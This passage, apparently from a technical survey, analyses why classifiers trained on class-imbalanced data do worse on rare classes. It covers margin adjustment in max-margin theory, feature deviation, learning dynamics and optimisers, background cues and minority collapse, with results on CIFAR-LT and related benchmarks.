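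The average of the two error rates is lowest when $b = 0$, where both classes have the error $Q(am)$. Even then, $a$ is lower than it would have been with balanced data. Solving the equations for $n$ = 10,000, $d$ = 4,000 and $m$ = 1.75 shows how much this raises the error.

| Classifier | $a$ | Minority error | Majority error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions known, boundary halfway | 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
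| Max-margin, π = 0.5 | 0.75 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Max-margin, π = 0.15 | 0.72 | 25.1% | 3.1% | 14.1% |
| The same with $b = 0$ | 0.72 | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Max-margin, π = 0.01 | 0.45 | 99.2% | under 0.1% | 49.6% |
| The same with $b = 0$ | 0.45 | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |

At π = 0.15, moving the boundary removes nearly all the error that imbalance added, leaving the average error only 0.8 points higher than with balanced classes. At π = 0.01, it lowers the average error of an almost useless classifier to 21.5%, which is still 12 points higher than with balanced classes, because the minority has only about 100 examples, too few for the classifier to find a good direction. A classifier can therefore have equal error rates on the two classes and still do much worse than one trained on balanced classes.

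The last row also shows a limit of margin adjustment. With π = 0.01, the boundary at $b = 0$ lies beyond the closest majority training examples, so it misclassifies some of them. No positive $\tau$ can move the boundary to $b = 0$, because margin adjustment always fits all the training data. Even an extremely large $\tau$ would leave the minority's error at about 37%. Shifting the logits after training can move the boundary to $b = 0$ because it doesn't have to fit every training example.

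### When there are too few rare examples

Lyu and colleagues also analysed more extreme imbalance, in which π shrinks while $m$, $d$ and $n/d$ all grow. The outcome depends mainly on how $m$ compares with $d/n_{\min}$, the squared length of the noise that remains after averaging the features of the $n_{\min}$ minority examples.

In this setting, the max-margin direction is close to the line between the two class averages. Writing $v = d/(4n_{\min})$, their proof implies that the average margin of a new minority example is roughly

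$$\frac{m^2 - v}{\sqrt{m^2 + v}} \;\;\text{without adjustment}, \qquad \frac{m^2}{\sqrt{m^2 + v}} \;\;\text{with } b = 0$$

When $v$ is much smaller than $m^2$, both expressions are large, and both error rates go to zero without any adjustment. When $v$ is much larger than $m^2$ but much smaller than $m^4$, the unadjusted margin is far below zero. The classifier then labels nearly every new minority example as majority, although a suitable $\tau$ would bring both error rates close to zero. When $v$ is much larger than $m^4$, even the adjusted margin is near zero, and no choice of $\tau$ does better than guessing.

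They simulated this with $d$ = 2,000, about 4,300 training examples and $m^2$ of about 7.3, and found the same three regions. The theorem puts the borders between regions at roughly 200 and 20 minority examples, but these are only orders of magnitude, so the real transitions are gradual.

### Noise from the majority

A weight vector built from training examples also contains their noise, and Mor and Carmon show how most of that noise can come from the majority. They let $d$ grow while the number of training examples stays fixed. The noise in each example has length about 1. The class means are perpendicular to each other and have squared length $s/\sqrt{d}$, where $s$ is the class's signal strength, so they are tiny compared with the noise when $d$ is large.

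In this limit, all the training examples lie on the margin. If the classifier has no offsets, every example has the same influence. The weight vector of a class is then the sum of its training features, minus a term that is the same for every class. To decide between a minority class $y$ and a majority class $k$, the classifier compares a new feature with the difference between the two sums.

Suppose that the new example belongs to $y$. Each of the $n_y$ training examples of its class contributes $s/\sqrt{d}$ to the comparison, for a total of $n_y s/\sqrt{d}$. The examples of class $k$ contribute nothing useful, because their mean is perpendicular. But all $n_y + n_k$ examples contribute noise, with a total standard deviation of $\sqrt{(n_y + n_k)/d}$. Dividing the signal by the noise gives the error:

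$$E_y = Q\!\left(\frac{s\sqrt{n_y}}{\sqrt{1 + n_k/n_y}}\right)$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $n_y = 50$, the argument is $3.54/\sqrt{2} = 2.5$ and the error is 0.6% if the other class also has 50 examples. If the other class has 5,000, the argument is $3.54/\sqrt{101} = 0.35$ and the error is 36%. Class $y$ has 50 examples in both cases, so the entire increase comes from the other class's 4,950 extra examples. With more than two classes, the formula gives the probability that one particular class $k$ beats the true class, so the total error can be higher.

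Margin adjustment multiplies each class's sum by its required margin. Mor and Carmon found that the best margins are proportional to $1/(s_c n_c)$, or simply $1/n_c$ when all classes have the same signal strength. Each sum then becomes an average, and the noise of the majority largely cancels out. The error is

$$E_y = Q\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1/n_y + 1/n_k}}\right)$$

This is 0.02% with 50 rare and 5,000 majority examples, compared with 0.6% with 50 of each. Additional majority examples help when the margins are right.

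### Ratio and count

The two formulas separate the effect of the imbalance ratio from that of the number of rare examples, which are hard to tell apart on image benchmarks. The table uses $s$ = 0.5 throughout.

| $n_y$ | $n_k$ | R | Error, equal margins | Error, best margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 500 | 10 | 14% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 100 | 36% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 21% | 21% |
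| 5 | 500 | 100 | 46% | 13% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 100 | 13% | under 0.01% |

With equal margins and a large ratio, the error is roughly $Q(s\sqrt{n_y/R})$. Multiplying the ratio by 100 is then as harmful as dividing the size of the rare class by 100 at the same ratio. With the best margins and many majority examples, the error is roughly $Q(s\sqrt{n_y})$, which does not depend on the ratio. In this model, the right margins can therefore undo the harm done by the ratio, but the harm of having few rare examples remains unless more are added.

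The row with 50 and 5,000 examples matches the smallest and largest classes of CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100, and the row with 5 and 500 matches those of CIFAR-100-LT. The correction removes almost all of the error in the CIFAR-10-LT case and about 70% in the CIFAR-100-LT case. Better boundaries also helped real networks more on CIFAR-10-LT, but they removed much smaller shares of the excess error, at most two fifths on CIFAR-10-LT and about a tenth on CIFAR-100-LT. This may be partly because real classes overlap in ways that the model leaves out.

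The formulas also explain why undersampling (deleting majority examples until the classes are the same size) can help even though it discards data. With equal margins, cutting the majority from 5,000 examples to 50 reduces the error on the minority class from 36% to 0.6%. With the best margins, keeping all 5,000 works even better.

### With and without an offset

Lyu and colleagues found that margin adjustment does not change the direction of the boundary, while in Mor and Carmon's formula it works by removing noise from the weight vectors. The two results are consistent because the formula applies to a classifier without offsets. Its boundary must pass through the origin, so changing the margins can only rotate it.

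When training also learns offsets, Mor and Carmon's equations for two classes give a weight vector close to the difference between the class averages, even with equal margins. The majority's noise mostly cancels out, but the offset is badly wrong. As $d$ grows, the offset stays about the same size while the signal shrinks, so the minority's error approaches 100% however slight the imbalance. Mor and Carmon confirmed this in simulations with $d$ = 100,000, where a small difference in class sizes made the classifier fail. Correcting the margins then shifts the boundary, as in Lyu and colleagues' theorem. If the classes have equal signal strengths, the error after correction is the same with and without offsets.

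The final layer of a network normally includes offsets, so the version with offsets is closer to practice. But its extreme failure rate depends on letting the dimension go to infinity and on training until the classifier is effectively the max-margin solution.

### Which margins should rare classes have?

The papers recommend different margins. Cao and colleagues derive their rule, $n_c^{-1/4}$, by minimising the sum of two upper bounds, with no assumption about the shape of the data. Lyu and colleagues minimise the actual average error for two Gaussian classes. Their best margin ratio depends on π, $m$ and $n/d$ in a complicated way, but it grows roughly like $\sqrt{1/\pi}$ when π is small and $m$ and $n/d$ are fixed. As π shrinks, the limit on distortion allows a push of about $\sqrt{d/(\pi n)}$ on each minority example, and the boundary has to move by a similar amount. For two classes,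 this scaling is close to the $n_c^{-1/2}$ rule that Lu and colleagues derived for the worst class. Mor and Carmon's $1/n_c$ rule assumes that $d$ is far larger than $n$, so that every example lies on the margin, and that all classes have the same signal strength.

The table applies each rule to both models. The middle columns show the errors in Lyu and colleagues' simulation, where R is about 5.7. The last column uses Mor and Carmon's model without offsets, with 50 and 5,000 examples and $s$ = 0.5.

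| Margin proportional to | Margin ratio at R = 5.7 | Minority error | Majority error | Minority error, 50 against 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal margins) | 1.0 | 25.1% | 3.1% | 36% |
| $n_c^{-1/4}$ | 1.5 | 19.2% | 4.8% | 14% |
| $n_c^{-1/2}$ | 2.4 | 14.6% | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| $n_c^{-1}$ | 5.7 | 9.2% | 11.5% | 0.02% |

In Lyu and colleagues' simulation, the best ratio is about 4.4, between the last two rows. Their square-root rule describes how the ratio grows as π shrinks, so it need not give the right value at π = 0.15. The average error is not very sensitive to the choice of ratio. It is 12.0% with $n_c^{-1/4}$, 10.8% with $n_c^{-1/2}$ and 10.3% with $n_c^{-1}$, the last of which is almost the same as at the best ratio.

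In both Gaussian models, the best margins for rare classes are larger than those the bound gives. Neither model gives a universal exponent, because the best margins also depend on the dimension and on how far apart the classes are. For example, if rare classes have stronger signals than common ones, $1/(s_c n_c)$ gives them less extra margin than $1/n_c$. On real images, one would have to estimate the signal strengths or, as most papers do, tune the exponent on held-out data.

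### Real images and fine-tuned networks

Mor and Carmon first tested their predictions outside the Gaussian model on fixed features of CIFAR-10 images from CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with captions. They trained a kernel classifier on these features, which compares images by the distance between their features and acts like a linear classifier in a space with infinitely many dimensions. The classes had between 5 and 500 training images. The plain max-margin classifier had a high error on its worst class, especially with offsets, and the best tuning was close to the tuning derived from the theory. Class-dependent temperature, which scales each logit by its own class's factor, failed as predicted when most classes were of medium size. The predictions were less accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the classes differ more in signal strength.

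They then fine-tuned the whole CLIP network on imbalanced subsets of CIFAR-10 with different numbers of classes, and the results only partly agreed with the theory. Class-dependent temperature did about as well as margin adjustment, although the theory includes cases where class-dependent temperature fails with any tuning. But it was much more sensitive to the choice of exponent, and it left some training examples misclassified, as Mor and Carmon had predicted.

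The theory also did not reliably predict how far to shift the logits after training. Menon and colleagues subtract a multiple of $\log n_c$, whereas Mor and Carmon's analysis gives a shift proportional to $n_c$. The proportional shift performed slightly better than the logarithmic one with ten classes, but worse on the two subsets with fewer classes, where the imbalance could be greater.

Mor and Carmon suggest that these differences arose because fine-tuning stopped long before the limit the theory describes, and because it changed the features as well as the classifier. A third possibility is that the last layer of a real network has too few dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100 has 512 features and 12,406 training images, the reverse of the case in which $d$ is much larger than $n$. Such a network can still fit all its training images, but mainly by learning features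 that a flat boundary can separate.

Both theories treat the features as given and assume that, within a class, the features of training and test examples come from the same distribution. In these theories, all the overfitting therefore happens in the final linear classifier. A deep network trained from scratch also adjusts its features to the training images. It may fit the 50 images of a rare class partly by moving their features to a region where the features of new images of that class do not fall.

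## Why do test images of rare classes land away from the training images in feature space?

Suppose a network separates 50 training photographs of trucks from everything else partly by details that only those 50 happen to share. The training trucks then lie well inside their own region of feature space, but a new truck without those details produces a weaker response and may land among the cars, which would be an example of feature deviation.

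### The distance between average features

*Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2020) traced the overfitting of rare classes to feature deviation. The paper's measure starts by scaling every feature to length one. For each class, it then takes the distance between the average training feature and the average test feature:

$$D_c = \left\| \bar h_c^{\text{train}} - \bar h_c^{\text{test}} \right\|$$

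The training average uses only $K$ random images of the class, where $K$ is the size of the smallest class, and the reported figure is the mean over 1,000 such draws. Without this step, $D_c$ would be larger for small classes even if training and test features had the same distribution, because an average over 50 images is less accurate than an average over 5,000. If the features of a class have total variance $v$ and the test set has 1,000 images per class, the expected squared distance between the two averages is

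$$v\left(\frac{1}{n_c} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)$$

This is 0.0012$v$ for a class with 5,000 training images and 0.021$v$ for a class with 50, so the typical distance would be about four times larger for the small class. The difference disappears when every class contributes 50 training images.

Even with equal draws, smaller classes had larger deviations. Ye and colleagues later applied the same measure to CIFAR-10 at $R = 100$ and found that the deviation grew during training under both the exponential and the step profile.

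Part of $D_c$ may come from scatter in the test features rather than a change in their average direction. The average of unit vectors that point in different directions has a length below one. For example, if the training features of a class all point the same way, and the test features scatter evenly around that direction with an average cosine of 0.8, the two averages have lengths 1 and 0.8. $D_c$ is then 0.2, even though both averages point in the same direction. The training features of a class tend to shrink towards a single point late in training, so this effect is probably not negligible.

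Whether a displacement causes an error depends on its direction as well as its size. If a test feature differs from a training feature by $\delta$, its margin over a rival class $c$ differs by $(w_y - w_c)\cdot\delta$, so only the part of $\delta$ along $w_y - w_c$ can cause an error.

Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker (2019) examined logits in *Overfitting of Neural Nets under Class Imbalance*, a study of medical image segmentation. The network labels every pixel of a scan, and the structure of interest, such as a brain tumour, covers only a small part of it. When the network overfitted, the logits of rare-class test pixels shifted towards the decision boundary and some crossed it, while those of the common class hardly changed.

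However, a shift in the logits does not prove that the features deviate. In Lyu and colleagues' simulation, training raises the margins of the minority class's training examples more than those of the majority's, so the minority's logits shift more between training and test even though its features have the same distribution in both.

### Features outside the training range

*Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* measures how far the test features of a class extend beyond the range of its training features. Suppose that one entry of the feature runs from $a$ to $b$ over the training images of a class and from $a'$ to $b'$ over its test images. The gap for that entry is

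$$\max(0,\, b' - b) + \max(0,\, a - a')$$

The gap for the class is the average over all entries. It is zero if every test value lies within the training range.

The paper's experiments used ResNets on four datasets with exponential profiles: CIFAR-10 and SVHN at $R = 100$, CIFAR-100 at $R = 10$, and CelebA at $R = 40$, with five hair types as classes. With each of four loss functions, the range gap rose gradually, if unevenly, from the common classes to the rare ones. It was also two to almost four times larger for misclassified test images than for correctly classified ones. This second result is a correlation, and an unusual photograph is likely to be hard to classify and to have extreme feature values in any network, including one trained on balanced data.

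The paper also bases a remedy, called expansive oversampling, on the measure. After ordinary training, the method freezes the features, creates artificial features for the rare classes, and retrains the final layer for ten epochs. To create each artificial feature, it takes a rare training example that has an example of another class among its ten nearest neighbours, moves a random part of the way towards that neighbour, and keeps the rare label. (The formula in the paper's pseudocode has the opposite sign, which would move the feature away from the neighbour, but the text describes a move towards it.) SMOTE, an older method, places artificial examples between two examples of the same class, so it can't extend the range.

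The table gives the test accuracy, averaged over classes, for networks trained with cross-entropy. Both kinds of oversampling worked on the same frozen features.

| Collection | No oversampling | SMOTE | Expansive oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.6% | 73.9% | 75.8% |
| SVHN | 88.1% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.9% | 57.6% | 57.9% |
| CelebA | 76.0% | 79.7% | 80.4% |

SMOTE does not change the range gap, yet it achieves between two fifths and four fifths of the improvement that expansive oversampling does. The rest might come from the wider range. But artificial rare examples close to other classes also push the boundary away from the rare class, much as margin adjustment does, and that alone could raise accuracy. Expansive oversampling reduces the measured gap only by adding artificial points to the training side, so the test images' features do not move.

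### The effect of sample size on the range

A larger sample usually has a wider range. For a feature that follows a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is 2.25 in 50 draws, 3.24 in 1,000 and 3.68 in 5,000. A rare class with 50 training images and 1,000 test images should therefore have some test images outside the range of its training images, even if the network treats all classes alike.

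The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If training and test features have the same distribution, the larger of the two maxima is simply the maximum of the pooled sample. With 1,000 test images, the expected amount by which the test maximum exceeds the training maximum (counted as zero when it doesn't) is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{n_c+1000}] - \mathbb{E}[M_{n_c}]$$

where $M_n$ is the maximum of $n$ draws. The table applies this to four of the class sizes in CIFAR-10-LT, in units of one standard deviation.

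| Training images | Expected training maximum | Expected excess of the test maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.68 | 0.05 |
| 1,077 | 3.26 | 0.18 |
| 232 | 2.79 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.01 |

The smallest class's gap is about 20 times the largest class's, without any overfitting. The gap grows steadily as classes get smaller, as *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* found in real networks. The exact figures depend on assuming a normal distribution, and real features often can't go below zero, which limits the gap at the lower end. But for any continuous distribution, the highest value in the pooled sample comes from a test image with probability $1000/(1000+n_c)$, which is 17% for a class with 5,000 training images and 95% for one with 50.

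The paper's algorithm takes the training range from all the images of each class, so its results combine this sampling effect with any real deviation. Drawing 50 training images from every class before computing the ranges, as the distance measure does, would make the classes comparable. A stricter control would compare images within one class. CIFAR-10-LT omits 4,950 of the 5,000 truck images, so one can pass 50 of the omitted trucks through the trained network and measure how far the test trucks extend beyond their range. Any gap would be due to sample size, because the network did not train on those 50 images. If the 50 trucks in the training set gave a larger gap, the excess would be the effect of training on them.

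### The order in which networks learn the classes

Equal draws remove the sampling effect from $D_c$, so its growth in rare classes still needs an explanation. Ye and colleagues trace it to the early part of training, when the network classifies most of the rare images as common ones. With two classes and a single weight vector $w$, the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's feature is

$$\nabla_h \ell = (p - y)\,w$$

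where $p$ is the predicted probability of the common class, and $y$ is 1 for a common image and 0 for a rare one. The length of the gradient is thus proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class.

Suppose there are 5,000 common images and 50 rare ones. At the start, the wrong-class probability $p$ is about 0.5 for every image, so the common images together have 100 times the influence of the rare ones, and the network reduces the loss fastest by labelling everything as common. This pushes $p$ close to 1 for each rare image, but the rare images together outweigh the common ones only after the average $p$ of the common images has fallen below about 1%.

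From then on, training has to move the features of the rare images across a boundary that already suits the common class. Ye and colleagues found that in a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 with the exponential profile, the gradients were much larger for the class with 50 images than for the class with 5,000. They argue that these large gradients push the rare training features further than necessary, and away from where new images fall.

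To make the process visible, they trained a ResNet-32 with two-dimensional features, which they could plot. They used four CIFAR-10 classes, two with 5,000 training images each and two with 50 each. At epoch 20, the network assigned every training image of the two rare classes to a common class. By epoch 160, it separated the training images almost perfectly, but most test images of the rare classes lay close to a boundary with a common class or on the wrong side of it.

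The plots fit the explanation but don't establish it. The gradient on a feature shrinks once the network classifies the image correctly, so a large gradient early on doesn't imply that the feature will end up too far away. Fifty images may also be easy to memorise no matter when the network learns them. A useful comparison would be a network trained on 50 images of every class, so that no class is learned earlier because it has more images. If the deviation were as large in that network, the small number of images would be enough to explain it.

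Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) analysed the initial drop in minority accuracy mathematically in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*. Let $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\text{maj}}$ be the gradients of the average loss on each class. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the minority's loss by about

$$-\eta\left[\pi\,\|g_{\min}\|^2 + (1-\pi)\, g_{\min}\cdot g_{\text{maj}}\right]$$

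If the two gradients are opposed enough, the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, so the minority class's loss rises. When the gradients are equally long and $R = 100$, this happens whenever the cosine of the angle between them is below −0.01, so even a slight conflict is enough. Giving each class's gradient the same length and weight prevents this when every step uses the whole training set.

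Networks usually train on small random batches, and Francazi and colleagues found that this makes the direction of the minority class's gradient noisier. In CIFAR-10-LT at $R = 100$, a batch of 128 images contains on average half an image of the rarest class, and about 60% of batches contain none.

Mustapha and colleagues measured the loss and training accuracy of each class on 30 tabular data sets. The loss on the minority usually rose before it fell, as the formula allows. The number of minority examples mattered as well as the ratio. One data set with $R$ of about 111 had about 1,290 minority examples, and the network trained on it learned the minority more slowly than the majority but without the initial collapse. Two other data sets, with ratios of 42 and 36, had similar separation between classes, but the collapse occurred only in the one with a ratio of 36, which had seven minority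 examples.

Mustapha and colleagues also repeated minority examples until the classes were equal in size, which should remove most of the majority's head start. Accuracy on new minority examples generally improved, mostly with a loss of accuracy on the majority, but a large gap remained on the most imbalanced data sets. This suggests that the order of learning is not the whole explanation, although they also stopped training earlier in this experiment.

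### Optimisers that learn the minority sooner

If the delay caused the deviation, an optimiser that shortened the delay should also narrow the gap on test images. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) studied the delay for minorities that need not be labelled classes. They compared simplified versions of three optimisers. Gradient descent stood in for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and changes every weight by the same amount, stood in for Adam. Spectral descent, which equalises the size of the update across the directions of a weight matrix, stood in for Muon, a newer optimiser.

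The analysis assumes that the minority's contribution to the gradient is no longer than a limit proportional to $\psi$, a number that depends on the minority's share of the data. As long as the total gradient is longer than this limit, gradient descent lowers the majority's loss whatever the minority looks like. Lezane and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how long this phase lasts. The bound grows like $1/\psi^2$ for gradient descent and like $1/\psi$ for the other two methods, so making $\psi$ 100 times smaller multiplies the first bound by 10,000 and the others by 100.

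Upper bounds cannot show which method is faster on a particular problem, so Lezane and colleagues timed gradient descent and sign descent in linear regressions on two data sets. The bounds suggest that the ratio of the two times should grow like $1/\psi$. It grew like $1/\psi^{0.90}$ on one data set but only like $1/\psi^{0.37}$ on the other.

They then tested the real optimisers, using AdamW (a variant of Adam) as the second optimiser. On CIFAR-10, they removed car images to make cars the minority class, and averaged accuracy over the first 30 iterations.

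| Optimiser | Minority | Majority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.0% | 92.9% | 6.9 points |
| AdamW | 91.8% | 95.5% | 3.6 points |
| Muon | 96.5% | 98.4% | 1.9 points |

These are presumably accuracies on training images, since both groups reached 99% after iteration 40. They measure how quickly each optimiser fits the minority but not how well the network recognises new cars.

The results on other kinds of data were similar. In a task that separated lodgepole pine from all other forest types, aspen made up 1.6% of the examples but had no label of its own. Early in training, AdamW was 12.5 points more accurate than SGD on aspen but less than 3 points more accurate on the majority. In a small language model, the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens (words or parts of words) rose at first and then fell with AdamW and Muon, while with SGD it rose throughout the experiment.

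The choice of optimiser clearly affects the delay, but there is less evidence that it affects the final gap. Menon and colleagues obtained about the same average test error on the long-tailed CIFAR benchmarks with Adam as with SGD. Adam doesn't always prevent the initial collapse either. Mustapha and colleagues used it in the experiments where minority accuracy fell to zero.

### Temperatures and weakened features

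Two training methods try to counter feature deviation directly. *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* proposed class-dependent temperatures, which leave room for the deviation instead of preventing it. During training, the loss divides each logit by a temperature $T_c$ that is higher for rarer classes:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/T_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c/T_c}}, \qquad T_c = \left(\frac{n_1}{n_c}\right)^{q}$$

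Here $n_1$ is the size of the largest class and $q$ is a constant to tune. With $R = 100$ and $q = 0.2$, the temperature is 1 for the largest class and 2.5 for the smallest. A logit of 10 for the smallest class counts as only 4 in the loss, so training keeps raising it. At test time the network uses the logits without dividing them, and the larger logit can make up for a weaker response to new images. But in linear theory, Mor and Carmon found cases where no choice of temperatures works.

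Ye and colleagues' method, major feature weakening, tries to stop the network from fitting the common classes first. Partway through the network, it mixes the features of a common image with those of another random image but keeps the common image's label:

$$\tilde g_1 = (1-\lambda)\,g_1 + \lambda\, g_2$$

The random weight $\lambda$ is at most 0.5 and is larger for more common classes. Mixing makes common images harder to fit, so the network learns the classes at a more even pace. It also reduces the gradient on rare images. When a rare image is the second image in the mixture, it receives part of the common image's gradient, which opposes its own.

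The method greatly reduced $D_c$ on CIFAR-10. In the four-class experiment, it raised test accuracy from 78.3% to 83.7%. The next table, from Ye and colleagues' results at $R = 100$, compares both methods with τ-normalisation, which rescales only the final layer's weight vectors and does not change the features.

| Benchmark | Cross-entropy | τ-normalisation | Temperatures | Feature weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
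| CIFAR-10, exponential | 71.1% | 75.1% | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, step | 65.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100, exponential | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.3% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100, step | 39.9% | 45.2% | 47.0% | 46.9% |

Feature weakening improves on cross-entropy by 7.4 points on CIFAR-10 with the exponential profile. Menon and colleagues gained 8.1 points on the same benchmark by adjusting the logits after training, without changing the features. A gain of this size therefore does not prove that smaller deviation caused it, especially since feature weakening also weakens the final layer's preference for common classes. The results on CIFAR-10 with the step profile are better evidence that feature weakening affects the features, since it gained almost twice as much there as τ-normalisation.

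Another result doesn't fit the explanation so well. Ye and colleagues derive the smaller gradients for mixed features that go straight to the final layer. Mixing after the last of the four groups of convolutional layers is closest to that case, but it raised accuracy under the step profile only from 65.8% to 67.4%, while mixing after the second group raised it to 80.1%. The benefit may come largely from a general regularising effect on the middle layers. Any method that stops a network from fitting its training images too closely could reduce the deviation, whatever caused it.

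### Retraining the final layer on the deleted images

A final layer retrained on fresh images can correct for displaced features, as in Cao and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. In a similar experiment, Dablain and colleagues trained a network on imbalanced data, froze its features, and retrained the final layer on the full balanced training set, including the images left out of the imbalanced set. The table gives the test accuracy, averaged over the classes, for networks trained with cross-entropy.

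| Collection | Imbalanced training | Final layer retrained on all images | Balanced training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.6% | 78.6% | 92.7% | 30% |
| SVHN | 83.3% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 20% |
| CelebA (men and women) | 87.7% | 92.7% | 96.9% | 55% |

On CIFAR-10, the new final layer recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy, even though it was trained on 5,000 images of the rarest class instead of 50. Part of that gain came from correcting a misplaced boundary, so displacement explains even less of the loss. Most of the remaining errors presumably occur because the features of different classes overlap, which would mean the network never learned to tell some of the images apart.

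The experiment may understate what a new final layer can do. The frozen layers had already trained on all 5,000 images of the largest class but only 50 of the smallest, so the features of the common classes were probably more tightly clustered in the retraining set than on test images. Part of the unrecovered accuracy is also due to the imbalanced sets having fewer images in total.

### Backgrounds and other accidental cues

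A network could learn poor features for a rare class because the few training images happen to share something irrelevant. Suppose that 60% of all photographs of Arctic foxes show snow. The chance that five random photographs all show snow is about 8%, whereas a random set of 500 will almost certainly include some without it. Images can also share lighting, camera angle or nearby objects by chance, so a class with five images is likely to have several such coincidences. A network that relies on one of these coincidences, such as snow, will fit the training images but respond weakly to a fox on grass.

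Dablain and colleagues found that networks rely on fewer entries of the feature vector for rare classes. They multiplied each of the vector's 64 entries by the matching weight in the final layer to get its contribution to the logit. For the four rarest classes of CIFAR-10 at $R = 100$, the two largest contributions were enough to beat the strongest rival class on over 90% of training images. The largest contribution averaged 8.3 for those classes and 2.6 for the six more common ones. When the training data were balanced, it was between 1.5 and 3.4 for every class.

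On test images that the network misclassified, many of the strongest features of the rare classes were only about half as large as in training. We would expect this if the network depended on a few details that new images often lack. But weak features also lower the logit for the correct class, which makes a mistake more likely, so selecting misclassified images partly guarantees the result. The measurements don't show whether the strong features respond to, for example, the shape of a truck or the colour of the road.

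*OFBD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the network's feature maps into object and background regions. It compared each class's average background feature under long-tailed training with its average under training on the full dataset, and found a larger difference for rare classes. Sample size is again a problem, because an average over five backgrounds has ten times the sampling error of an average over 500. The paper also tracked the share of the gradient that fell on background regions. This share increased more for rare classes during long-tailed training, though it also fluctuated more.

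Their remedy keeps a selected region of a training image and replaces the surroundings with part of another image. It also reduces the weight of places in the feature map that look like background. On CIFAR-100-LT at $R = 100$, adding both steps to cross-entropy training raised accuracy on the Few classes from 9.1% to 23.9% and left accuracy on the Many classes almost unchanged. Adding them to six stronger methods raised accuracy on Few by 2.4 to 7.4 points. At $R = 400$, with a contrastive method from 2022 as the baseline, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on Few and fell by 3.7 on Many, which is closer to the trade-off from moving a decision boundary.

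Chen and colleagues also tested the same contrastive method on altered ImageNet-LT images.

| Test images | Contrastive method | With background debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 40.2% | 42.0% |
| Background only | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Object on a different background | 31.2% | 38.2% |

The network recognised a fifth of the images from the background alone, when guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so it clearly uses backgrounds. But these figures cover all classes together, so they don't show whether it uses backgrounds more for rare classes. Running the background-only test separately on the Many and Few classes, and again on a network trained on balanced data, would show whether it does. The debiased network had also trained on images similar to the swapped-background composites, which makes its large gain on them less surprising.

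Comparing ways of choosing the regions also casts some doubt on the explanation. If the benefit came from separating objects from their backgrounds, more accurate outlines should help more. On CIFAR-100-LT, choosing the region with a dedicated segmentation model gave 52.4% accuracy, barely better than the 52.2% from random regions. A selector that learned which regions still led the classifier to the right label gave 54.2%. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from better training examples in general, not specifically from removing misleading backgrounds.

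## Does the geometry of the last layer explain the gap?

Late in training, a network maps the training images of each class to a tight cluster in feature space, and the clusters and the final layer's weight vectors form a regular arrangement. Class imbalance distorts this arrangement. Some researchers see the distortion as a cause of poor accuracy on rare classes and have proposed two opposite remedies.

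### Neural collapse on balanced data

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020, after training networks on balanced data long past the point where the training error reached zero. The features of each class converged towards their average. The class averages, measured from the centre of all the classes, became equally long and as far apart in angle as possible, and each class's weight vector in the last layer pointed the same way as its average. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages is $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.

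Whole networks are too complicated to analyse exactly, so Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, kept only the final layer. In their model, the feature $h_{c,i}$ of the $i$-th training image of class $c$ is a free variable, as if the earlier layers were flexible enough to give each training image any feature at all. Training chooses the features and the weight vectors together:

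$$\min_{w,\,h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\ell(h_{c,i},\,c) \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \|w_c\|^2 \leq E_W, \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i \|h_{c,i}\|^2 \leq E_H$$

The limits $E_W$ and $E_H$ stand in for weight decay, the L2 penalty on a network's weights. Without them, longer vectors would always lower the loss.

For given weight vectors, finding the best feature is the same minimisation problem for every image of a class. That problem has one solution, so all the images get the same feature and form a tight cluster. Fang and colleagues proved that when the classes are equally large, the best arrangement is the even one that Papyan and colleagues observed.

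It is harder to prove that training reaches this solution. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, proved that it does in a free-feature model with balanced classes, but only from a special starting point. They also found that training can stay near other arrangements for an arbitrarily long time.

### Minority collapse

For imbalanced data, Fang and colleagues used the step profile, with $K_{\text{maj}}$ majority classes of $n_{\text{maj}}$ images and $K_{\min}$ minority classes of $n_{\min}$ images. With five classes of each kind and $R = 100$, the minority classes together account for 1/101 of the weight in the average loss, but their weight vectors share one length limit with the majority's.

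If the five minority weight vectors became identical, the network could not tell these classes apart, and its loss on each of their images would be at least $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. This would add only 0.016 to the average loss, or 0.0016 at $R = 1{,}000$. As $R$ grows, using the available length to separate the majority classes eventually lowers the average loss more than using it to keep the minority classes apart.

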